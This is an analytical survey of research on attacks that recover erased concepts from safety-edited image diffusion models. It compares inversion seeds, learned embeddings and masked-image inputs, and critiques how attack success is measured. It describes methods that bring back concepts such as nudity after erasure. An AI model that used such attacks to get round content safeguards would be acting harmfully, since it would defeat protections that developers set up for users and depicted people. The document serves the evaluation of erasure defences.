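# Telling recovered knowledge from supplied evidence in attacks on concept-erased image generators

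## What is an erased concept, and what would count as recovering it?

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of content. Developers mostly want to remove nudity, imitations of living artists and likenesses of real people. They edit finished models because training a new one on filtered data is expensive and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an openly released image generator that took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

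Attacks on erasure followed within months. Some attackers look for other words that bring back the erased concept. Others give the model an image of the concept, part of an image, or a starting point computed from one. If an attacker puts in a picture of a church and gets a picture of a church back, the output alone doesn't show whether the model still had the information or the attacker supplied it.

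### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Most of these experiments use latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Such a model has two parts, which developers train separately.

One part is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z_0$, and its decoder turns $z_0$ back into an image nearly the same as $x$. The autoencoder is general-purpose, and many different generators can use the same one.

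The other part is a denoising network, which works on latents. During training, a fixed noise schedule mixes each latent with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ starts at 1 (no noise) and falls towards 0 (almost pure noise) as the step number $t$ rises. The network receives $z_t$, the step number and a text condition $c$, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts $\epsilon$ well. Generation works in reverse, starting from a seed latent of pure noise and subtracting a little of the predicted noise at each step, often for 50 steps. The decoder then produces the image. Many experiments use a deterministic procedure called DDIM, under which the same seed latent, text and weights always give the same image. The seed latent is therefore an input alongside the text, and an attacker can choose it.

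Text enters the network through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and two matrices in each layer, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn those vectors into "keys" and "values". The keys determine which regions of the unfinished image each word affects, and the values determine what the word contributes there. At each step the generator also runs the network with an empty prompt (null text). If the prompt is "church", the difference between the two predictions is roughly what that word adds, and the generator exaggerates this difference to push the image towards the prompt.

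### What erasure changes

The method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, turns this difference around. It fine-tunes a copy of the denoising network against the frozen original. Write $e_{\text{null}}$ for the noise that the original predicts with null text, and $e_{\text{church}}$ for the noise that it predicts, from the same noisy latent, with the prompt "church". Given the prompt "church", the copy learns to predict

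$$e_{\text{null}} - \eta\,(e_{\text{church}} - e_{\text{null}})$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. After training, the prompt "church" pushes the image away from churches. The procedure needs no outside images, since the original model supplies both predictions. It comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the prompt, while ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to how a thing looks whether or not the prompt mentions it.

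*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which edits $W_k$ and $W_v$ without training. UCE solves a least-squares problem for new versions of the two matrices, which map the vector for "church" to the keys and values of some other phrase. It can also keep the outputs for a list of chosen concepts as close as possible to what they were. The edit takes less than a minute.

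Both groups tested ten easily recognised objects, including a church, by generating 500 images per object and running a standard image classifier on them. With the original model, the classifier found a church in 73.8% of the images. UCE reduced that to 8.4%. ESD-u removed the crosses but left the buildings, so the classifier still found a church in 54.2% of its images, although its average over the ten objects was 12.6%.

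Neither method changes the autoencoder, so the decoder will still turn the latent of a church into a picture of a church. In the denoising network, UCE changes only those two matrices per cross-attention layer.

Researchers still use these 2023 methods. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses both as baselines, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD to generators that predict a velocity instead of noise. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE because UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Researchers have also attacked newer generators. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that erased concepts returned in Flux, a transformer-based model.

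In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways such an edit could affect a concept. Under *guidance-based avoidance*, the word "church" no longer steers generation towards churches, but the model can still make them and some other input might get it to do so. Under *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes church images improbable under any input. The word still steers generation towards churches, but the model produces something similar that it can still make.

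Prompting the erased model with "church" cannot separate the two, because either way the model produces a coherent picture without a church, and a diffusion model does that even when given a nonsense string. Lu and colleagues therefore increased the strength of each edit and observed what replaced the concept. Under gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, the outputs often converged on one consistent substitute. Under ESD they were more varied and closer to what the model makes with no prompt. Destroying the concept also harmed unrelated ones, with classification accuracy on them at 52.2% after gradient ascent, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

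Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods make the model avoid the concept without destroying its knowledge of it, though they add that the distinction isn't absolute. Part of their evidence is ambiguous because it comes from tests that give the model an image of the concept. If the model generates a church in such a test, the church may have come from that image or from what the model still knows.

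### What the attacker's input carries

Some inputs already contain much more information than others about what a church looks like. We can call this information the supplied evidence. The table gives Lu and colleagues' results for models they edited with UCE, averaged over ten objects including "church".

| Input | Supplied evidence | Outputs classified as the erased object |
| --- | --- | --- |
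| The concept's name | The word only | 4.4% |
| A prompt found by automated search | A few tokens | 26.8% |
| Extra random noise during denoising | None in the noise itself | 21.9% |
| A learned embedding | A vector fitted to 100 images | 71.2% |
| An unfinished image after 5 of 50 steps | A very noisy layout | 42.7% |
| An unfinished image after 10 of 50 steps | A less noisy layout | 62.1% |
| An image with its central square masked out | About four fifths of the picture | 69.1% |

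In the noise test, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and kept the one that a separate image-text model rated closest to the concept, so 21.9% is a best-of-24 figure. The unfinished images came from the original model, which could still generate churches. It ran the first steps, and the erased model ran the rest.

A learned embedding is an invented "word" for a concept. To make one for "church", the attacker takes some pictures of churches and adjusts a vector on the text side until the frozen model, given that vector, predicts the noise in those pictures well. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tests such vectors against seven erasure methods. With them, the share of outputs recognised as churches rose from 0.8% to 87.4% on ESD and from 10.0% to 82.2% on UCE. The vector comes from images but holds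 far less information than they do, and the model has to build new pictures around it from random noise.

Two more kinds of input carry a complete picture. One is a whole image, which *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) feeds to erased models either alone or with the prompt. The other is a seed latent obtained by inversion, in which the attacker runs the generation process backwards from a target image to find a noise-like starting point from which the model will regenerate it. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested inversion on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats. With ordinary prompts, the erased object appeared in 26.5% of images from ESD models and 18.5% from UCE models. With inverted latents and null text, it appeared in 92.9% and 94.9%. For Receler, a method trained to withstand adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 15.0% to 94.4%.

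Weng and colleagues note that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". They still take the result as a sign that erasure disrupts the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. They may be right, but the high rates alone don't show it.

### What attack success rate records

Nearly all of these results are attack success rates. *REFORGE* (2026) defines the measure as the fraction of adversarial queries that elicit the erased concept, and for nudity it uses an automatic detector with a confidence threshold of 0.45. In symbols, with $N$ attacker inputs $u_i$, an erased model $G$ and a detector $f$ that returns 1 when it finds the concept and 0 otherwise:

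$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(G(u_i))$$

The input $u_i$ appears in this formula only inside $G$, so an attack that produces an image of a church from a single word gets the same score of 1 as an attack that merely returns a photograph of a church that it was given as input.

In the masked-image test in the table, Lu and colleagues' classifier judged the whole picture, most of which the attacker had supplied. They report little to no meaningful filling-in of the masked square for gradient ascent and for STEREO, another method designed to resist attacks. The classifier still found the erased object in 61.7% and 63.8% of those pictures. Scores on this test vary little across seven erasure methods, from 61.7% to 69.1%, and the unedited baseline gets 77.7%. Scores for learned embeddings vary much more, with 0.6% for gradient ascent and 71.2% for UCE. Because the masked-image score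 changes so little between models, it probably reflects mostly the input.

The measured success rate also depends on the detector and on the other criteria an image must meet. In *Erased but Exploitable (2026)*, erased models have non-zero success rates even without an attack. One prompt attack in that paper sometimes succeeds when the only test is a nudity detector, but it consistently fails when images must also meet thresholds for quality and prompt matching. Results vary with implementation too. The erasure method ESD left churches in 54.2% of images in its developers' test, but in 0.8% when Pham and colleagues ran it.

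The original model, with nothing erased, produced a recognisable church for only 79.6% of Pham and colleagues' prompts, so 100% isn't the natural ceiling either. Their score on the ESD model was higher, at 87.4%, so it can't simply measure the fraction of the concept that survived.

### Three explanations of a success

Suppose an erased model produces a church after an attack. There are at least three possible explanations, and they predict different results for a never-trained model, meaning a working generator whose training data contained no churches.

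One explanation is **retention**, meaning that the erased model's weights still hold information about churches, such as their steeples and tall, pointed windows. The edit stopped the word from activating that information, but the attack activated it another way. If so, the never-trained model should fail on the same input, or do much worse. This is the usual reading in the literature. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for instance, describes tests with masked and unfinished images as attempts to "extract residual knowledge" from the weights. This reading is most convincing when the input contains little information about the concept. Pham and colleagues checked it on a small scale for learned embeddings, and found that the technique worked significantly worse for a handwritten digit left out of a model's training data.

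In **reconstruction**, the input specifies the church completely and the model reproduces it as it would any other picture, so the weights need not contain anything about churches. The never-trained model should then succeed about as often as the erased one. *TINA* (2026), which introduced a refined inversion attack with null text, treats the reconstruction of a target image as "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists". Five months later, the extended version, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), withdrew that inference. It found that even a network with random weights could produce a recognisable version of the target image, and concluded that visual resemblance alone does not establish that a model has retained knowledge.

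**Combination.** The input supplies part of the church, such as the outline of a tower and the position of a door, and the weights supply features not specific to churches, such as brick, glass, perspective and how light falls on a roof. (With nudity, the general features would be skin texture and body shape, which any model that can draw people must keep.) A model never trained on churches, but trained on houses and castles, should then succeed too. One trained only on faces should do worse, and a random-weight network worse still. Success should also fall as the attacker removes parts of the input that show the church.

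A never-trained model can separate retention from reconstruction, but if it also produces a church, we still don't know whether it copied the church from the input or completed it. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the input or what the control model learned. More than one explanation can also be true at once. If an attack worked on 80% of inputs with the erased model and 60% with the never-trained one (invented numbers), only the 20-point gap would be evidence of retention.

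This makes the never-trained model the standard for forgetting. Machine unlearning, the wider field of removing the influence of training data, uses the same standard. Pham and colleagues describe its aim as a model that behaves as though it had never received the data being removed. Gandikota and colleagues explicitly set a different goal for ESD. They wanted to erase a high-level visual concept, which the model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its training data, rather than simulate the absence of particular images.

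The two goals diverge for ESD-u's half-erased churches. A tall gabled building without a cross could be a remnant of "church", or it could be what any model would draw after learning about town halls and barns. The answer depends on what the never-trained model was allowed to learn, and whoever builds that model has to decide what belongs to the concept.

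## Why can a diffusion model reproduce an image of something it never learned?

Weng and colleagues' inverted latents brought erased objects back in more than 90% of images. At least part of that success comes from the sampler's arithmetic and does not depend on what the model has learned.

### Running the sampler backwards

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced DDIM as a faster way to generate images from existing diffusion models. Each step has two parts. The network predicts the noise in the current latent $z_t$. The sampler substitutes this prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, for the true noise in the mixing formula used in training, and solves for $\hat z_0$, a guess at the finished latent:

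$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The sampler then puts some noise back, as much as a latent at step $t-1$ should have. It reuses the predicted noise for this instead of drawing new noise:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

No random number enters, so the seed latent fixes the result. To go the other way, from image to seed, we eliminate $\hat z_0$ from the two equations and solve for $z_t$:

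$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

with $a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ and $b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$. This relation is exact, but $z_t$ appears on both sides. To compute the noisier latent we need the network's prediction at that latent, which we don't have yet. Standard inversion gets around this by using the prediction at the latent it does have:

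$$z_t \approx a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c)$$

Neighbouring latents are similar, so each substitution introduces only a small error, but the errors add up along the path. Smaller steps reduce the total error. When Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the mean squared error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 500.

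More computation per step also helps. Xiang and colleagues start from the standard estimate of $z_t$ and adjust it by gradient descent until the two sides of the exact relation agree. They do this on the erased model, with null text. They adjust the estimate because standard null-text inversion lost details of the target image even on a model with nothing erased. They attribute this loss to the missing text, which they think normally guides the predictions.

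*EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) found nearly the opposite. On 5,000 everyday photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, standard inversion had an error of 0.030 without text and 0.420 with a caption at full strength. The caption's strength may explain the difference. The paper reports that the exaggerated effect of the prompt is inconsistent from one step to the next, so the prediction at one step is a poor substitute for the prediction at a neighbouring one.

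Whichever account is right, these errors are numerical, so a more accurate inversion can raise the attack success rate on an erased model without changing the model's weights.

### Every image has a seed

The sampling step looks simpler after a change of variables. Let $u_t = z_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and let $s_t = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ be the ratio of noise to signal. Then

$$u_{t-1} = u_t + (s_{t-1}-s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

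Each step moves the latent along the predicted noise by a distance that the schedule sets. As the steps shrink, the process becomes a differential equation, $du/ds = \epsilon_\theta$. The network in effect assigns an arrow to every point at every noise level, and generation follows the arrows. If the arrows vary smoothly, exactly one path runs through each point, and we can follow it in either direction. Every finished latent therefore has one seed, and generating from that seed reproduces the latent. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* derived the general form of this equation in 2020 and describes encoding "any datapoint" into a latent.

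Nothing in this argument requires the arrows to be any good. Take an imaginary network that always predicts zero noise. The $b_t$ term disappears, so inversion just multiplies the latent by $a_t$ at every step and ends with a faint copy of the target. Generation scales the copy back up. The reconstruction is perfect, and the network knows nothing about anything. (Anyone who looked at that seed would see that it wasn't noise, but the output alone wouldn't reveal the problem.)

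A seed latent has exactly as many entries as the latent it regenerates, so it has room for the whole picture. The weights determine how the seed encodes the picture, but they don't have to contribute any of its content.

Standard inversion with a finite number of steps is only approximate, but Wallace and colleagues showed how to make it exact. Their method, EDICT, keeps two copies of the latent and updates them in turn, each with the noise that the network predicts from the other copy. Undoing an update requires only the copy that the update left unchanged, which removes the circularity. The reconstruction error on the same photographs was 0.015, the same as when they pass through the autoencoder without diffusion. EDICT needs no extra training, and its algebra would work with any function in place of the network.

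EDICT returns the original picture, up to rounding, even though it approximates the model's differential equation poorly. *Rex* (2025), a later paper on reversible solvers, classes EDICT as a "zero-order method", whose error at each step shrinks only in proportion to the step size, and considers it generally unsuitable in practice for that reason.

Training could matter in one way. Reconstructions from ordinary inversion sometimes fail badly, and *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) argues that step-size errors alone can't explain it. Most possible images are very improbable under a trained model. Generation has to stretch a small patch of seeds over a large region of such images, which turns a tiny error in the seed into a visible error in the picture. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, reconstruction error rose with the amount of stretching.

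If so, a model should be worse at reproducing things it never learned, because it assigns those images low probability. A successful inversion would then be some evidence that the model had learned what the image shows. The strength of that evidence depends on how much worse the model is at reproducing things it never learned, which we can test in a model whose training we know.

### Churches from a model of dog faces

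In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a diffusion model trained only on dog faces and used it to invert images of human faces, churches, bedrooms, galaxies and simulated emission from interstellar dust. They then regenerated each image deterministically, without changing the model's weights.

Their model works directly on pixels, so the denoising network produces the whole image. This avoids a complication in Stable Diffusion, whose general-purpose autoencoder can already draw a church from a compressed latent. The pixel model's images are 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, so a seed consists of 196,608 numbers.

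The table gives the mean absolute error of the reconstructions and some measurements of the seeds. The last column is the accuracy of a linear classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained to tell each kind of seed from dog seeds.

| Images | Reconstruction error | Distance between two seeds | Distance of average seed from dogs' average | Classifier accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog faces (the training domain) | 0.073 | 607.4 | – | – |
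| Human faces | 0.073 | 611.4 | 33.3 | 0.97 |
| Churches | 0.074 | 609.9 | 33.2 | 0.99 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 611.2 | 26.0 | 0.99 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 612.4 | 54.7 | 1.0 |
| Simulated dust emission | 0.077 | 609.1 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The dog model reproduced dogs as accurately as human faces and slightly less accurately than bedrooms, which suggests that knowing the subject didn't help much. Galaxies had the lowest error, probably because so much of a galaxy photograph is dark sky. Zhu and colleagues list four inversion methods for an older type of generator trained on human faces, with errors on human faces ranging from 0.062 to 0.092. The dog model did better than three of the four.

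So the instability effect, if it exists here, is too small to show in the average. An average over pixels could hide occasional bad failures, and Zhu and colleagues didn't run a classifier on the reconstructions. But their example images are easy to recognise, and a classifier would presumably label most of the church reconstructions as churches. An inversion attack would then appear to recover churches from a model trained only on dogs.

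The dog model learned from photographs that also contain edges, shadows, eyes and blurred backgrounds, and some of that may help it reproduce a church. The experiment therefore can't distinguish pure reconstruction from a combination of the input with general visual features. It does show that a model can reproduce a church without having learned anything specific to churches.

The seeds resemble random noise in the distances and angles between them. Two independent arrays of random noise of this size should lie about $\sqrt{2\times196{,}608} \approx 627$ apart, and the distances for every kind of seed are within about 3% of that. Measured from the origin, the angle between two seeds is close to 90 degrees, as it is for random noise, whereas the angle between two of the original images is about 75 degrees. On these measures, a seed made from a human face is about as noise-like as one made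 from a dog's.

The linear classifier still distinguished human seeds from dog seeds 97% of the time. The average human seed is 33.3 away from the average dog seed. Under the rule that Zhu and colleagues apply, two clouds of Gaussian noise in this many dimensions become separable at a distance of about 21.

A seed can look like noise on simple measurements and still carry detectable information about the picture it came from, before the network has generated anything. The classifier may not be detecting anything like "human face" in it, though. Zhu and colleagues found that faint low-level features of the image remain visible in the seeds, and two photograph collections can easily differ in brightness or background, so the classifier could be using those differences instead.

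Their main purpose was to generate new pictures of subjects that a model had never seen, rather than to reconstruct existing ones, and they produced some. Their method inverts 1,000 images of the new subject, fits a Gaussian distribution to the resulting seeds, and picks points on a curve between a real seed and a random draw from that distribution. It then discards the roughly 84% of candidates whose distances and angles don't match those of the real seeds. The unchanged model generates images from the rest.

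Astrophysicists rated the resulting galaxies 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the dust images 1.52. The quality was limited, but better than that of the fine-tuned model they also rated (1.84 and 1.35). This matters for an erasure test because an output that differs from every target image may still come from a seed close to the ones the attacker supplied, so it isn't automatically evidence of knowledge either.

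### Face generators that could draw cars

Similar results appeared earlier with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make an image in one pass instead of many denoising steps. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) took StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of human faces, and searched for inputs that would make it produce other pictures. They found such inputs for cats, dogs, paintings and cars.

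A GAN has no exact inverse, so the search ran 5,000 steps of gradient descent for each image. StyleGAN normally feeds one vector of 512 numbers to all its layers, and searching for such a vector didn't give reasonable results. The search worked when it used a separate vector for each of 18 layers, 9,216 numbers in all. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how much the input could specify.

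Unlike the dog model, the face generator reconstructed faces clearly better than other images. The remaining error, in the units Abdal and colleagues use, was about 0.31 for faces, 0.74 for cats, 1.27 for cars and 3.45 for paintings. Reconstruction quality was therefore some evidence of what this generator was trained on, which is hardly the case for deterministic diffusion.

Blending the inputs found by the search was more useful. Blending the inputs for two faces gave convincing intermediate faces. Blending those for two cars failed, and blends between different kinds of non-face image showed the outlines of human faces. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers produced a face even when the final image was a car, and that the later layers covered the face with the car. They conclude that any type of image can be embedded but that "only the embedding of faces is semantically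 meaningful".

The exact input reproduced the car, but nearby inputs showed what the generator had learned. Diffusion models behave similarly when we disturb the sampling.

### Adding randomness turns the face back into a dog

DDIM is one end of a family of samplers. The general update adds fresh noise $n$ at every step:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \sigma_t\, n$$

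A parameter $\eta$ scales $\sigma_t$. At $\eta=0$ the last term vanishes and we have DDIM. At $\eta=1$ we have the original random sampler, DDPM, which can produce very different pictures from the same seed.

Zhu and colleagues ran the seed of a human face through the dog model. As they raised $\eta$ from 0 to 1, the face gradually turned into something like a dog. They call this *mode interference*, meaning that the output falls back into the domain the model was trained on. They show example images but give no rates, so we don't know how often it happens at a given $\eta$.

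The arithmetic above suggests why this happens. The dog model's predictions for a noisy human face are presumably poor, but this doesn't matter in a deterministic replay, because generation removes whatever wrong noise the inversion added. Fresh noise pushes the latent off the path the inversion took. The errors then no longer cancel, and the image starts to depend on the model's predictions, which were learned from dogs.

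Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Blessing of Randomness*, proved a general version of this. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of latents at step $t$ when the model generates normally, and $\tilde p_t$ the distribution when the latents come from somewhere else, such as inverted photographs. They measure the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero only if the distributions are the same. Under deterministic sampling the gap at the end equals the gap at the start:

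$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_0\,\|\,p_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

An invertible map only relabels points, so it can't bring two distributions closer together. Random sampling does bring them closer, and its noise keeps pulling the outputs towards what the model normally makes. The proof assumes that the model's predictions are accurate, and it needs a further condition on the data to show how fast the gap closes.

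Nie and colleagues wanted better image editing, and this pull helps by removing artefacts. In a test of erasure, we could use the same pull to learn about the weights. Suppose we invert a picture of a church, or add noise to it, up to some intermediate step, and let three models finish it with null text and fresh noise. The original model should often return a church, because churches are among the images it normally generates. A never-trained model should drift towards houses or castles. If the erased model behaves like the original one, its weights are contributing information about churches. Deterministic replay can't show this, because all three models would return the picture.

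A success rate from random sampling is still hard to interpret without the other two models' rates for comparison. Almost nothing of the church survives if we start from nearly pure noise, so with null text even the original model could draw anything. If we start late in denoising, the layout is already there and every model may keep it.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an unfamiliar subject tolerates more randomness when the latent is closer to a finished image and when the subject is less like the training domain. In the dog model, churches tolerated more randomness than cats did. So a church that survives a moderate amount of noise may just be far from anything the model would turn it into.

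The noise also has to be freshly drawn. Nie and colleagues describe an existing procedure that computes the noise values needed at each step to lead the random sampler back to a given image. When those values replace $n$, the sampler reproduces the image perfectly even at $\eta=1$. An attack that uses this procedure isn't really random, because the attacker has supplied the image again through the noise.

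## Does a likely starting latent show that the model remembers the concept?

An attacker can find a seed that reproduces almost any picture, but that seed might be so unlike random noise that ordinary generation would never start from it. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) therefore hypothesize that a properly erased model has no seed that is both likely as random noise and able to regenerate a high-quality image of the erased concept.

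Checking how likely the starting latent is improves on measuring the success rate alone, because an erasure method could in principle pass this test. An edit that made church images improbable under every input might push their starting latents far outside the range of ordinary noise. If those latents instead stay about as probable as the ones for everyday photographs, the edit seems to have blocked the word but left the model able to generate the images.

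### Forty-two erased models

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a fish). It covered nine erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, but not every method was available for every concept, which left 42 erased models. For each picture of a concept, Rusanovsky and colleagues used the erased model to compute a seed and then to regenerate the picture from that seed. Their inversion method, ReNoise, refines each step by averaging several noise predictions. They also gave it the picture's caption, so text played some part.

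They measured the quality of the regenerated picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1 and MSE as the mean squared error,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels. Every 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. At 25 dB, the level they treat as high quality, a typical pixel is off by about 6% of the full range.

They measured how probable a seed is by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the density that standard Gaussian noise has at that point. A lower NLL means a higher density. Because the raw values were hard to interpret, they compared them with those of a reference set, everyday photographs from a collection called COCO that don't show the concept. Their *relative distance* is

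$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(\text{NLLs of concept seeds},\ \text{NLLs of random noise})}{\text{EMD}(\text{NLLs of reference seeds},\ \text{NLLs of random noise})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one histogram has to shift to match another. If $d$ is near 1, the concept's seeds are about as close to random noise as those of ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a high $d$, which Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate with an invented distribution that scores 43. With one seed per picture, the highest value they found in a real model was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD.

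The table's results come from the supplement to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), which lists 2.43 for that same model. Each range covers all the erased models for one concept, and "detected" is the share of regenerated images in which a classifier found the concept.

| Concept | PSNR, original model | PSNR, erased models | Detected, original | Detected, erased | $d$, original | $d$, erased |
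| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 34.21 | 34.05–34.32 | 100% | 100% | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 96% | 96% | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.29–32.50 | 96% | 94–98% | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.40–31.41 | 78% | 76–78% | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 82% | 80–86% | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 |
| Van Gogh | 27.61 | 27.17–27.60 | 88% | 88% | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

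On every measure, the erased models look much like the unerased model. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that erased models do not forget. They got a similar result on Flux with an adapted version of UCE, with PSNR above 34 dB and $d$ below 0.8.

But the erased models may match the original closely either because the edits removed almost nothing or because the test responds to something the edits don't affect. Testing a model never trained on churches would help to decide between these explanations, but Rusanovsky and colleagues didn't do this. If the starting latents for its churches were much less likely, or the churches themselves much worse, the test would be detecting knowledge of churches.

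### What the likelihood of a seed measures

A seed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has $4\times64\times64 = 16{,}384$ numbers. For a seed $z$ with $k$ entries,

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2$$

The first term is a constant, about 15,056. In random noise, each $z_i^2$ averages 1, so the second term averages 8,192 and the expected total is about 23,248. The variance of the total is $k/2$, which gives a standard deviation of about 90. Nearly every random seed therefore scores between 23,000 and 23,500.

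Rusanovsky and colleagues report an NLL of 23.05K for the seed of one church picture. This is about 2 standard deviations below the expected value, which is only a little unusual for random noise.

The seed in which every number is zero has the lowest possible NLL, 15,056. This is about 90 standard deviations below the average, so the seed's density is far higher than that of any seed a user will ever draw. When Rusanovsky and colleagues started from it with the prompt "cat", the picture was poor.

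In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 16,384 times. The single most probable sequence is all heads, but it will almost certainly never come up, because vastly more sequences have about 60% heads. Similarly, Gaussian density peaks at the origin, but the region around the origin has very little volume. Almost all random seeds lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ from the origin. The denoising network trained on noise from that shell, so it never learned to handle an all-zero start.

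This is why *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* compares NLLs with those of random noise instead of treating the lowest as the best. That correction is right, but a larger limitation remains. The NLL depends only on the length of the seed, because the sum of squares is the only part of the formula that varies. The church seed has a length of about 126.4.

Any array of numbers can have the right length. If we took the latent of a church photograph, added no noise, and rescaled it to length 128, it would score exactly like average random noise, even though it would still plainly contain the church. The imaginary network that always predicts zero noise would do even better on raw likelihood, because the faint copy it leaves behind is close to the all-zero seed. Xiang and colleagues saw something similar in random-weight networks, where the length of inverted latents collapsed.

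A typical length also doesn't show that the image is probable under the model. For a deterministic, invertible sampler, the two are related by

$$\log p(z_0) = \log p(z_T) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T}\right|$$

where $z_T$ is the seed and $z_0$ the finished latent. The last term measures how much generation stretches the space around the seed. If an edit made generation stretch each of the 16,384 directions by an extra 1% around churches, the log-probability of those images would fall by 163, nearly two standard deviations of the seed's own score, without any change in the seed's length. The relative distance leaves this term out. An edit could therefore make churches much rarer while their seeds stayed in the usual shell.

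### Plain skies and brushstrokes

If the score depends on length, we need to know what makes one inverted seed longer than another. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) generated images from known random noise, using several models with nothing erased. They then inverted the images and compared the resulting seeds with the original noise. The seeds showed traces of the pictures. Neighbouring values were correlated, and the values varied less where the picture was plain, as in sky or sea.

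In SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the values had a standard deviation of 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for random noise. For a seed of 16,384 numbers, those figures imply that an entirely plain picture and an entirely detailed one would differ by about 1,350 in NLL, which is 15 times the standard deviation of NLL for random noise. This is only a rough guide to the erasure experiment, which used an older model and a different inversion method. ReNoise penalises correlations between neighbouring values, but Staniszewski and colleagues found that earlier inversion methods don't fully solve the problem.

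The results for the original model also show that relative distance can fall below 1 without any erasure, although Rusanovsky and colleagues write that such a score suggests something is wrong with the model, or that it erased only the text route to a concept. The original model scores 0.52 for tench and 2.17 for parachutes, a difference that must come from the pictures and how the model encodes them. The score for parachutes also drops to 0.59 in the original Flux model, with a different inversion method.

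The published values are consistent only if the ratio uses squared distances, so a ratio of 2.49 means that the parachute seeds were about 1.6 times as far from random noise as the reference seeds. Taking square roots of the values in the supplement gives distances from random noise of 621 for parachute seeds and 399 for reference seeds in the ESD model, compared with 673 and 457 in the original model. Both sets moved closer to random noise after erasure, and the ratio rose because the reference seeds, which come from everyday photographs, moved proportionally more. The parachute seeds therefore became more typical after erasure, even though they produced the highest score in the test with one seed per picture.

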